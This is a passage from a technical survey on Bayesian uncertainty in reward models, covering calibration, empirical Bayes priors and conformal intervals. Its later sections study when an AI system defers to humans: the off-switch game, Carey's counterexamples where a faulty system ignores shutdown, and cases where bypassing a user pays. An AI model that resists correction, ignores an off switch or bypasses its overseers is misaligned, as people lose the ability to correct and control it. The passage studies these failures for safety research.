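| Summaries, 150 training comparisons per user | 11.6 points | 12.2 points |

These figures average over users who took part in training and users who did not, so calibration could be worse for new users than in the table. A much simpler correction might achieve some of the same improvement. Dividing all of an overconfident model's reward differences by one well-chosen number brings its probabilities closer to 50 per cent, but the comparison doesn't include a model corrected this way.

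The variance that makes the predictions more cautious measures how much the styles disagree about a pair of answers, not how uncertain the system is about the user. Suppose a user gives equal weight to two styles, whose rewards for answer a exceed those for answer b by 3 and by 1. The user's own reward difference is 2, which implies an 88 per cent chance of choosing a. The formula treats the disagreement as uncertainty and lowers the chance to 84 per cent. It would do so even if the weights had been estimated exactly from a million of this user's choices. The added caution still improves calibration when the model is overconfident for some other reason.

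### Reading a user's history in context

A developer can also put a user's earlier comparisons into a language model's prompt and ask it to score new answers. This method has no explicit prior, but training on many users gives the model an implicit one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether such models use the choices in the prompt. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the user's history, so that it described someone with the opposite preferences. On average, 85.95 per cent of the predictions that had been correct before the swap stayed the same.

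A strong prior could justify some of this where nearly everyone prefers one answer, because a few contrary choices shouldn't then change the prediction. But on one of the datasets, a single reward for everyone was right only 50 per cent of the time, so there was no common preference to base such a prior on.

The models did use the history in some way. Adding it raised one model's accuracy on that dataset's training data from 48 to 97 per cent, but its accuracy on new data was only 53 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shortcuts such as which questions a user had asked before. The comparisons in the history were separate from those the model had to predict, but this evidently doesn't prevent memorising when a model can recognise each user's history.

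Their alternative changes some of the model's weights for each user. For every comparison in the user's history, it adds a multiple of the chosen answer's internal representation to the weights and subtracts the same multiple of the rejected answer's. Swapping the labels then reversed 78 per cent of predictions, and accuracy on new data rose from 53 to 75 per cent. They also retested earlier methods on models with about half a billion and one billion parameters. Swap-guided learning beat a single reward by less than one percentage point on the four-type data, compared with nearly five points in Kim and Kim's own experiments. The smaller models may explain the difference.

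The weight changes add up without limit. In the one-layer version that Wang and colleagues analyse, repeating a history once doubles its effect on the reward difference. A Bayesian estimate of a fixed preference would stabilise as similar choices accumulated, but this estimate keeps growing. The stated probabilities could therefore become far too extreme for users with much longer histories than those in training, and accuracy tests would not detect this.

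*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simple model of this kind can be wrong about new people even with unlimited data. The model represents each of a user's choices as the difference between the two answers' features, averages these differences, and multiplies the average by weights learned from earlier users. It therefore combines evidence linearly, but choice probabilities depend nonlinearly on preferences.

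For example, suppose every comparison is between a short and a long answer, and a user's reward for the short answer minus the reward for the long one is θ. If a short choice counts as +1 and a long one as −1, the user's average choice approaches tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for θ = 1 and 0.91 for θ = 3. If most training users have θ = 3, the model learns to estimate θ by multiplying the average by about 3.3. For a new user with θ = 1, the estimate is then 1.53. The model predicts an 82 per cent chance that this user will pick the short answer, when the true chance is 73 per cent, and observing more of the user's choices will not correct the error.

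Sun and colleagues conclude that binary choices alone are not enough for a system to adapt to new people, even with more expressive networks, but their theorem covers only a single layer with linear attention. In the example, the share of choices that favor the short option determines θ exactly, so a network that could invert the curve would get the right answer. Sun and colleagues propose also giving the model people's response times, because a quick choice suggests a strong preference.

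A learned prior can also omit preferences that matter to a new user. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies systems that give all users the same features and learn how much each user cares about each one. If no training user cares about an answer's tone, the users' choices contain no evidence about how to represent tone. Kang proves that total losses from bad recommendations stay bounded as the system keeps learning if the users' tastes cover every direction that could change the best answer. Otherwise, losses grow at least logarithmically for any learner in a broad class. The proofs concern a fixed set of users, so they don't show how much diversity is enough for a person outside it. Kang also notes that the evidence for personalised models is mixed, since some studies find that a single reward does as well or better.

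### Intervals when raters differ in consistency

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) do test coverage, but for a different quantity. They assume that all raters share one reward function, r, and differ only in how consistently they choose the better answer, c. The chance that a rater chooses answer a over answer b is σ(c(x) × (r(a) − r(b))), where x describes the rater, for instance by age or education. They estimate r and c together, and fix one part of c in advance to set the scale. They also allow c to be negative, for raters who tend to pick the worse answer.

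Treating the estimated consistency as exact would make the intervals for the rewards too narrow, for the same reason that treating an estimated prior as exact does. Liu and colleagues correct for this with a standard formula. Let I_r be the information the data contain about a reward when consistency is known, I_c the information about consistency, and J the overlap between them. The information left for the reward is

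I_r − J²/I_c.

If I_r and I_c are both 10 and J is 5, this leaves 7.5, and the interval becomes 15 per cent wider. The real calculation uses matrices because there are several rewards and consistency parameters.

In simulations with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons, nominal 95 per cent intervals covered the true reward parameters 95.8, 94.8 and 95.2 per cent of the time. But their average length was 2.55 with 200 comparisons and 1.26 with 600, while the true values were 0.25, 0.33 and 0.5. At these sample sizes, a typical interval would be too wide to determine whether a feature made an answer better or worse.

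The simulated choices were independent and followed the assumed model. Real raters usually make many choices each, and some are more careful than their age or education would predict. Choices by the same rater then share an error that the formula leaves out, so the intervals would probably be too narrow. The intervals also describe only the common reward, so if people want different things, an interval can cover the common value and still miss what most individuals want.

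### Coverage for new users

| Source | Inference and scoring use separate data | Uncertainty test |
|---|---|---|
| Raj | Yes, within each rater's ratings | None for individual intervals |
| Kim and Kim | No, in training | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Calibration of predicted choices |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | None |
| Liu and colleagues | No individual preferences to infer | Coverage of the shared reward |

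None of these five papers checks how often an interval for a new user's preferences contains the true value. Calibrated predictions are not a substitute for this check. In the population where 70 per cent of users always choose option A and the rest never do, a system that gives every new user a 70 per cent chance of choosing A is perfectly calibrated for first choices but wrong about every user, because each user's true chance is either 0 or 100 per cent.

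Researchers could run the missing test on PersonalLLM, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used, because each simulated user's reward is a known combination of existing reward models. They could keep some of these users out of training and give the system one, five or twenty comparisons from each. After putting the rewards on the same scale, they could count how often the system's intervals contain the true reward differences, separately for users with common and unusual tastes.

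## Tuning the prior of a single reward model on its own training data

Many developers train a single reward model on everyone's pooled judgments. Because they learn only one reward function, they can't estimate a prior from a population of users. But the model has many weights, and a prior over those weights has hyperparameters, such as the size of a typical weight. Developers can set these by hand, test several values on held-out data, or fit them to the same comparisons that train the model. The last option is empirical Bayes with the model's weights in place of people.

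### The marginal likelihood

Write w for the weights and η for the hyperparameters. The usual way to fit η is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior:

P(D | η) = ∫ P(D | w) P(w | η) dw.

A prior that allows very large weights includes some that fit the data extremely well, but it puts most of its probability on weights that fit badly, which lowers the average fit. A prior that keeps every weight close to zero may include none that fit. The average fit is highest for a prior somewhere between the two.

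The marginal likelihood also equals the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each comparison, given only the earlier ones. A value of η therefore scores well only if the model predicts comparisons it has not yet learned from. This gives some protection against overfitting, but less when the developer searches over many hyperparameters and keeps the best values.

Suppose a linear reward model scores answers on five features, such as brevity and politeness. The data alone suggest weights of 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, each with a sampling variance of 1. If the prior for each weight is N(0, A), each estimate follows N(0, 1 + A), as in the normal model for people. Apart from a constant, the log marginal likelihood is

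−15/(2(1 + A)) − (5/2) ln(1 + A),

where 15 is the sum of the squared estimates.

| Prior variance A | Fit (first term) | Cost of flexibility (second term) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.5 | 0 | −7.5 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −2.7 | −5.2 |
| 10 | −0.7 | −6.0 | −6.7 |
| 100 | −0.1 | −11.5 | −11.6 |

The total is highest at A = 2, which moves every weight a third of the way to zero. The fit alone would be highest at an infinite A, with no shrinkage. But five weights provide little evidence about A, and the data are still 24 per cent as probable under A = 10 as under A = 2. The plug-in posterior leaves out this uncertainty, as it did with ten users.

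### The effective number of parameters

With thousands of weights and unequal amounts of data about each, developers can find the maximum by repeating a simple update, which David MacKay's work on neural networks made popular in the early 1990s. Let λ = 1/A be the precision of the prior, dⱼ the precision that the data alone give for weight j, and mⱼ the posterior mean of that weight. Starting from a guess for λ, each round computes

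γ = Σ dⱼ/(dⱼ + λ), then new λ = γ / Σ mⱼ².

γ is the effective number of parameters. A weight that the data determine well adds almost 1 to it, and a weight about which the data contain no information adds 0. The update comes from setting the slope of the log marginal likelihood to zero, which requires the prior variance to equal the average of mⱼ² plus the posterior variance.

In the example every dⱼ is 1. Starting from λ = 1, γ is 2.5 and the squared posterior means add up to 3.75, so the new λ is 2.5/3.75 = 0.67. The next two rounds give 0.56 and 0.52, and the sequence settles at 0.5, which again corresponds to A = 2. The model then has 3.3 effective parameters out of five.

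In a large model, γ can be far below the number of weights. Suppose a reward model has a million weights, but its training comparisons determine only 50 combinations of them well and contain no information about the rest. The standard error of λ is then about 20 per cent, the same as if the model had only 50 weights. Using the number of weights in place of γ would make the fitted prior look much more certain than it is.

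### A separate prior for every weight

Using one shared λ assumes that all features matter about equally. A developer may instead fit a separate prior variance for each weight, so that irrelevant features drop out. This worked in Rizzelli and colleagues' regression example as data accumulated, but it can overfit badly when data is limited.

Suppose a reward model has 100 features and none of them matters, so every true weight is zero. Each estimate again has a sampling variance of 1. If the weights share a single prior variance, its fitted value is close to zero because the estimates vary no more than noise would make them, and the average squared error per weight is only about 0.01. If each weight has its own prior variance, the fitted variance is the squared estimate minus 1, or zero if that is negative. About 32 of the 100 weights then get a positive variance by chance, and the average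 squared error is 0.33.

The marginal likelihood does not reveal this problem. Its logarithm is about 12 higher on average with separate variances than with the shared one, so the data look more than 100,000 times as probable under the worse prior. Each separate variance has only one estimate to fit, so maximizing the marginal likelihood fits all 100 of them to noise. A hyperprior that ties the variances together, or a test on fresh comparisons, would expose the problem.

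### Gaussian-process reward models

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions. It treats the rewards of any set of answers as jointly normal, and a formula, the kernel, sets how strongly the rewards of two answers are correlated. A common kernel gives answers at distance d a correlation of exp(−d²/2ℓ²). The developer fits ℓ, the distance over which rewards stay similar, and the overall variance of the rewards. Given those two numbers, the posterior averages over all reward functions. Because Bradley–Terry choices are not normally distributed, both the posterior and the marginal likelihood need approximation.

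The fitted ℓ strongly affects the system's confidence. Suppose the system learns the exact reward of one answer and must predict the reward of another that is 100 words longer. If ℓ is 50 words, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.14, and learning the first reduces the variance of the second by only 2 per cent. If ℓ is 100 words, the correlation is 0.61 and the reduction is 37 per cent. If the fitted ℓ is too large, the system is therefore overconfident about answers unlike those it has seen.

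In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) note that researchers have successfully used linear and Gaussian-process reward models to choose which comparisons to ask people to make. Those models have few dimensions, so it is easy to sample from the posterior.

### When a hyperprior does not help

Averaging over the hyperparameters, so far the natural remedy for an overconfident fit, can fail. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013) prove this for a Gaussian prior over functions in *Honest Bayesian confidence sets for the L2-norm*.

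They write an unknown function as a sum of waves of increasing frequency. The size of wave i is θᵢ, and the data give a measurement Xᵢ of it with a noise variance of 1/n, so a larger n means more data. The prior is θᵢ ~ N(0, i^(−1−2α)), where α sets how smooth the function is likely to be. The posterior mean of θᵢ is

Xᵢ × n/(i^(1+2α) + n).

When n is one million, the estimate of the hundredth wave is half its measured size if α = 1, but only a ten-thousandth of that size if α = 2.

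The trouble comes from functions whose detail lies in separate groups of frequencies with long gaps between them. The gaps make the function look smooth, so the marginal likelihood favours a large α. The waves in the next group are each too small to stand out from the noise, but together they matter. In the function that Szabó and colleagues simulate, the hundredth wave has a coefficient of about −0.0006. If the fit selects α = 2, the posterior for that coefficient is roughly 0 ± 0.00001, which puts the true value 60 standard deviations away.

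They prove that for such functions the coverage of the empirical Bayes region falls to zero along a sequence of growing sample sizes, even if the developer enlarges the region by any fixed factor. With hierarchical Bayes, for every hyperprior on α there is some function for which the region either misses in the same way or is far larger than it needs to be. Unlike in the ten-user example, the data leave little uncertainty about the hyperparameter, but they favor a value that is wrong for covering the true function. This happens because the marginal likelihood measures how well the prior predicts the data, while coverage depends on the distance between the estimate and the true function.

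In the simulation, both methods missed the function at n = 10,000, captured it at 100,000, and missed it again at one million and five million. Each result comes from a single simulated dataset, so the results illustrate the theorem but don't measure coverage.

The repair is still a form of empirical Bayes, but it chooses α by estimating the error that shrinkage causes. For each α, the squared bias is the sum over waves of

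(share of the wave that shrinkage removes)² × θᵢ²,

and Xᵢ² − 1/n is an unbiased estimate of θᵢ². The method raises α from its lowest allowed value and stops when the estimated bias reaches a set multiple of the posterior's typical width. It then uses the ordinary posterior for that α, enlarged by a constant. The resulting regions have the stated coverage for every function in the class once n is large, and their size shrinks as fast as possible.

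This holds if the smoothest functions allowed are at most twice as smooth as the roughest. Over a wider range, no method can achieve both properties for every function. The constant is also a practical difficulty. If the lowest smoothness is 1, the bound on the function's size is 1, and the multiple is one third, the proof needs a region about 170 times as wide as the posterior's own. The simulation did not enlarge its regions, and they still contained the function at every sample size.

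Szabó and colleagues expect similar results for regression but caution that these don't follow automatically, and comparisons between answers are even further from the setting they studied. Still, a reward that changes gradually across most answers and drops sharply for a few narrow kinds might well cause the same problem. The ordinary marginal-likelihood method does give honest regions under an extra condition that excludes functions with long silent gaps, but a developer can't check that condition from the data alone.

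### Laplace approximations around a fine-tuned model

Neural networks have too many weights for an exact posterior. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a bell curve centred on the trained weights, whose width depends on how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away. *Laplace-LoRA*, introduced in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), applies this to LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a large model by training only small matrices added to its existing ones. In the notation of *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), the covariance of the weights is

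Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹,

where F is the curvature of the log-likelihood and λ the precision of the prior. To get the variance of one answer's reward, the method treats the reward as a linear function of the weights near the centre. Training thus fits the centre, and the prediction averages over the weights around it.

The value of λ matters most in directions with the least data. When λ is 1, a direction where F is 99 has a variance of 0.01, and halving λ hardly changes it. Where F is 0, the variance is 1, and halving λ doubles it. The stated uncertainty about unfamiliar answers therefore comes almost entirely from the prior. Maximising the marginal likelihood sets λ from the directions that the data cover and assumes that the same value holds elsewhere, which can't be checked with the training data.

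Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the method to reward models. They report that it had already considerably improved the calibration of fine-tuned language models, and *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes that result the same way. In their test, a seven-billion-parameter "gold" reward model took the place of human judges and labelled the training comparisons for a reward model a hundredth of its size. A language model then wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the small reward model picked the best of n answers.

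As n grew, the plain reward model eventually picked worse answers, as scored by the gold model. Subtracting a multiple of each reward's standard deviation or variance before choosing helped considerably. This is good evidence that the variances are larger for answers the model misjudges. It is weaker evidence that they are the right size, because the developer chooses the multiple. If every variance were four times too small, the developer could make the multiple of the variance four times as large and select exactly the same answers.

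### The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the averaging into the reward model. Their model gives each answer 1,024 non-negative factor activations and multiplies each activation by its factor's weight, which is the same for all answers. The reward is the sum of these products. During training, a network learns probability distributions over both the activations and the weights.

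Duan and colleagues describe the model as a hierarchical Bayesian extension of Bradley–Terry, but they do not estimate its priors from the data. Every activation and every shared weight has the same fixed prior, a gamma distribution with both parameters set to 1. They instead tune the weight of the KL term, which pulls the learned distributions toward those priors, and choose 0.00001 based on accuracy.

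For the shared weights, this is not far from Bayes' rule. With 40,000 training comparisons and a training objective that averages over them, the correct weight would be 1/40,000, or 0.000025. Under the chosen value, each comparison therefore counts as two and a half. If there were 400,000 comparisons, each would count as only a quarter. The activations belong to individual answers, so such a small weight causes the same excess certainty about them as in VPL.

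With 40,000 comparisons and a two-billion-parameter model, accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source rose from 68.8 to 74.2 per cent. On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, it rose from 64.5 to 72.5 per cent. The non-negative design may have contributed more to these gains than the prior. When Duan and colleagues weakened the KL term tenfold, the RewardBench score was 72.7 per cent, slightly higher than at the preferred setting, although the average over all their tests fell.

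The correlation between an answer's length and its reward also fell, from 0.49 to 0.12, on examples in which the worse answer is deliberately longer. This suggests that the model relies less on length. But accuracy and correlation depend only on the point scores, so a developer who wants to use the model's uncertainty estimates would still have to test them.

### Calibration when the system chooses its questions

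If a system uses its posterior to decide what to ask next, an error in the prior also affects which data it collects. Zhou and Biyik tested this with simulated robots. Their method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a normal distribution over 200 combinations of a small network's weights. After each comparison, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, which approximates the logistic curve as a straight line near the current estimate.

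Every method started with 8 labelled comparisons between short stretches of movement, then selected 60 more from a pool of 150,000 based on how informative they were likely to be. The labels came from the simulator's true reward, but roughly 5 to 15 per cent were wrong. On one walking task with three random seeds, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of five methods on the same ten-group measure that Lee and colleagues used. It came second on the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, behind an ensemble of five separately trained networks. Over all twelve tasks, PreferenceEKF and a much slower sampling method looked best calibrated.

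In a separate comparison with three seeds and five sampled models per method, PreferenceEKF's average log-probability for held-out choices was −0.22. The ensemble scored −0.52. A method that randomly switches off parts of the network scored −0.77, which is worse than the −0.69 it would have scored by predicting 50 per cent every time.

Zhou and Biyik set the prior's variance to 0.07 after trying a range of values, rather than fitting it by marginal likelihood, and found that the results were sensitive to it. When the prior variance was large and the assumed noise small, predictions on test data improved over the first few questions and then steadily got worse. They describe these effects in terms of test likelihood, so the test comparisons may have influenced their choice of variance. If so, the reported calibration is somewhat optimistic. A developer who can collect only 68 labels also doesn't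 have the 3,000 test comparisons used here.

The Laplace method in this comparison used a prior precision of 1,000, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03 per weight. Its poor results are therefore not evidence against Laplace approximations with a fitted prior.

All the methods did badly on labels from real people, and choosing which questions to ask did not help any of them. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the labels came from people with different preferences, which a single bell curve over one reward function can't represent.

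### Intervals for reward scores

A developer can also put an interval around each reward without trusting the prior. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called UARM. It uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of the intervals from held-out ratings.

1. Train a reward model to predict evenly spaced quantiles of the rating an answer will get, which divide the scale into bins of equal predicted probability.
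2. Set aside 20 per cent of the training data. For each rating in it, count how many neighbouring bins an interval needs to include that rating, always taking the narrowest block of bins.
3. Find the count that is large enough for 90 per cent of the set-aside ratings, with a small correction for sample size.
4. Use that count for every new answer.

With 999 set-aside ratings, the third step takes the 900th smallest count. If a new rating is exchangeable with the others, its count is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the interval includes the rating at least 90 per cent of the time. This guarantee holds even if the reward model is badly wrong, although the intervals will then be wide.

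The guarantee holds on average over answers, not for each kind of answer. It also applies to the next rating, which includes the rater's noise. An interval that usually contains the next rating is therefore only weak evidence of how well the system estimates the average rating that many people would give.

Pan and colleagues tested UARM on three datasets by selecting the half of the test answers with the narrowest intervals and measuring the squared error of the predicted ratings.

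| Data | Random half, plain model | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

The intervals evidently help identify answers with reliable scores. But doubling the width of every interval would leave all these figures unchanged, so the table does not test coverage. The results also omit average widths, which a developer would need to judge whether the intervals are narrow enough to be useful.

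### After the policy changes

Held-out ratings can establish coverage for answers from the same source as those ratings. But training a language model against the reward model changes its answers, so the new ones are no longer exchangeable with the old.

Suppose 10 per cent of the answers in the held-out data are very long and heavily formatted. The intervals cover 50 per cent of the ratings for these answers and 94.4 per cent for the rest, so average coverage is 90 per cent. If training raises the share of long, formatted answers to 60 per cent, average coverage falls to 68 per cent. Coverage for each kind of answer is unchanged, and rerunning the test on the old ratings would still give 90 per cent.

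Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such a shift may make UARM less reliable. Their abstract says that the method reduces reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model to get high scores for poor answers. But their experiments cover only the reward model, and the researchers leave wider tests of policy training to future work. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on a fixed set of recorded movements. The policies performed about equally well whichever method supplied the reward, even though the methods differed greatly in how well they predicted held-out choices.

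A developer can restore the guarantee by collecting new ratings for a random sample of the current policy's answers and repeating the third step. Checking whether coverage is still near 90 per cent takes about 300 ratings for a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The result holds until the next substantial round of training, so the developer has to keep collecting ratings as long as the policy changes.

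## What misplaced certainty does to a system that acts

An interval that is too narrow does harm only when a system uses it to decide something. In the ten-user example, one user scored 2 units above the mean, which we assume here is 0. The assistant can give this user its usual long answer, for a benefit of 0, or a short one, for a benefit of θ (a harm if θ is negative). The expected benefit of the short answer is 1 under both the plug-in posterior and Morris's corrected posterior, but the variance is 0.5 under the first and 0.836 under the second. If we treat both posteriors as normal distributions, the chance that the short answer does harm is 7.9 per cent under the plug-in posterior and 13.7 per cent under the corrected one.

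If the assistant has only these two options, the difference does not affect its choice, because the expected benefit is 1 either way. It can matter when harm counts for more than benefit. If a unit of harm counted twenty times as much as a unit of benefit, the short answer would have an expected value of 0.52 under the plug-in posterior and −0.21 under the corrected one. The difference can also matter when the assistant can ask first.

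### What a question is worth

Suppose the user knows θ and answers truthfully. The assistant then gives the short answer only if θ is positive. Without asking, it would give the short answer anyway. Asking therefore gains nothing when θ is positive and gains −θ when θ is negative, so its value is the average harm it prevents. For a bell curve with a positive mean m and standard deviation s, writing θ = m + sz gives

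value of asking = ∫ (−m − sz) φ(z) dz, over all z below −m/s,

= s φ(m/s) − m Φ(−m/s),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point.

| | Plug-in posterior | Corrected posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 7.9% | 13.7% |
| Value of a perfect answer | 0.025 | 0.064 |
| Value of one more noisy score | 0.001 | 0.014 |

If the time and annoyance of being asked count as a loss of 0.04 to the user, a system using the plug-in posterior acts without asking, while one using the corrected posterior asks first. If the corrected posterior is right, acting without asking is worse than asking by 0.024 on average.

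The last row replaces the perfect answer with one more score with a sampling variance of 1. The score is useful only if it might push the estimate below zero. The formula is the same except that s becomes s²/√(s² + 1), which measures how far the score is likely to move the estimate. The plug-in posterior now undervalues the question by a factor of 14 instead of 2.5, so overconfidence discourages ordinary, imperfect questions more than perfect ones.

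An answer is worth more if the assistant can use it repeatedly. If the same choice keeps recurring and the assistant has no other way to learn, even the plug-in system should give up 0.04 for a perfect answer that it expects to use twice. For the noisy score, it would have to expect 42 uses, while a system using the corrected posterior would have to expect three.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the same reasoning to study whether a machine would let people correct it. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to a human, U. It can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human.

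If the human knows U and chooses rationally, waiting gives the larger of U and 0. When the robot expects U to be positive, its gain from waiting is the value of a perfect answer, which is 0.025 for the first posterior above and 0.064 for the second. The gain is never negative, and it is zero only if the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone even if nobody has programmed it to obey.

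People also make mistakes. For a normal posterior with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting is

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(override).

The slope is how fast the user's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and an override is a user decision that goes against the system's best guess. Suppose the user judges U with a normal error whose standard deviation is 0.5, and so wrongly refuses a benefit of 1 about 2 per cent of the time. The gain from asking is then 0.118 − 0.124 = −0.006 under the plug-in posterior and 0.202 − 0.169 = 0.033 under the corrected one. A system with the plug-in posterior would therefore act without asking this user, even if asking carried no penalty.

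A system is sometimes right to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In the researchers' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its variance matched that of the true posterior.

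### Carey's counterexamples

Carey (2017) replied in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this reason to accept correction can disappear if the designers make a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the main example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the system calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

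The faulty system expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever the human says. In 5 per cent of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1, and the result is −50, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human cannot make the expected value positive.

An off switch that the system may ignore doesn't help. If the designers instead hard-code the system to obey it, the human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. The resulting value is 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But the hard-coded switch fails if the system can choose a course of action in which the switch isn't available. A large reward for shutting down makes working systems shut down too. Another proposal is to make the reward for shutting down equal to what the system expects from continuing, but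 this fails if the system can gain even a trivial amount by avoiding the switch.

Carey notes that an error in the prior can cause the same problems. Suppose the reward formula is right, but in 10 per cent of cases the system's prior gives θ = 1 a probability of zero. No instruction can change this belief, so the system takes the risky action and the losses are the same as before. An empirical Bayes fit that estimates the population's spread as zero produces this kind of prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that the robot starts with the correct distribution of U.

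These examples are constructed, so they show that a system can lose its reason to accept correction, but not how often this would happen. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that developers can verify separately and that works even if the prior is wrong.

### Later work on deference

Both papers are about a decade old, and later work has mostly tested their assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any kind of human error, and finds the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the original result holds only if human feedback carries no penalty, which fits with the 0.04 penalty above.

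*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files but doesn't know which of two operating systems the user has. The user knows which system they have but can't tell which one the code is for.

| User's system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
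| Older | +3 | −5 |
| Newer | −1 | +5 |

If all four combinations are equally likely and the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving the code only on the newer system, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average payoff is 7/4. Here the assistant is right to bypass a perfectly rational user and its certainty is not misplaced, so a refusal to defer does not prove overconfidence. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less.

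*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) comes closest to the value-learning setting, because its robot learns preferences from choices. In 1,000 simulations, a person made 30 noisy choices and the robot then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. A robot that used only its single best estimate never deferred. Three robots that kept some form of posterior all deferred in some cases, and they differed little even though two used rough approximations. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the human and the robot share the same prior, and they leave the effect of a wrong prior to future work. Their experiment therefore shows the effect of ignoring uncertainty altogether, but not of underestimating it by a third.

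The conditions have not changed much since. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human as requirements for deference. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes separate costs for asking and for overseeing, and gives a case in which more frequent asking makes the outcome worse. Other approaches avoid relying on the posterior. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a proposal by Nayebi that ranks goals in a strict order of priority and provably meets criteria for accepting correction without any uncertainty about preferences. This seems sensible for designers who doubt their priors, and it resembles Carey's shutdown module.

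### The optimizer's curse

A system that picks the option with the highest estimated value from among many will also overestimate that option's value on average, even if every estimate is unbiased before the system chooses. The option with the highest estimate usually has a high true value, but its estimate also tends to have a positive error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

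With three equally good options, the one with the highest estimate is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original figures. The excess falls to 0.54 if the true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about 2 for thirty equally good options.

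Shrinkage removes the bias if the prior is right. The posterior mean is then correct on average for every possible set of scores, so it is still correct on average after the system uses the scores to pick an option. If the prior is wrong, shrinkage corrects too little or too much. Suppose the system chooses among ten options whose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each score has a sampling variance of 1. The chosen option's true value averages 1.09.

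| Variance of true values that the system assumes | Average estimate for the winner | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no shrinkage) | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 0.65 |
| 1 (correct) | 1.09 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.65 |

A system that assumes a variance of 4 keeps 60 per cent of the bias. Its posterior variance is 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5, so its intervals are too wide and its estimate for the winner is still too high. Assuming too small a variance makes the intervals too narrow and the estimate too low, so a designer can't avoid both problems by always erring in the same direction.

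In this example, the system picks the same option under every assumption except complete shrinkage, because all the scores are equally noisy. Andrew Gelman similarly explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an overoptimistic estimate, not a bad decision. When some scores are noisier than others, a wrong prior variance can also change the choice. Suppose one option scores 1 with a sampling variance of 0.25, and another scores 2 with a sampling variance of 4. With the correct prior variance of 1, their estimates are 0.8 and 0.4. With an assumed prior variance of 4, they are 0.94 and 1.00, so the system picks the second option and loses 0.4 on average.

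Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the bias in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small test. They estimated the real differences between versions as in the normal model and used those estimates to shrink the winners' measured advantages. With a 16-question test, the winners' average advantage was off by 5.0 percentage points before shrinkage and 0.6 after. This is direct evidence that a fitted prior can correct most of the bias.

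Over complete runs, a rule that applied the correction with a prior from a pilot study gave no better final results than keeping the highest-scoring version. Part of the difficulty is that the system reuses the same test questions in every round. By the end of the runs that kept the highest-scoring version, the score on 16 reused questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 reused questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The tasks had right answers, so Hu and Tang's results concern noise in test scores rather than uncertainty about what people want.

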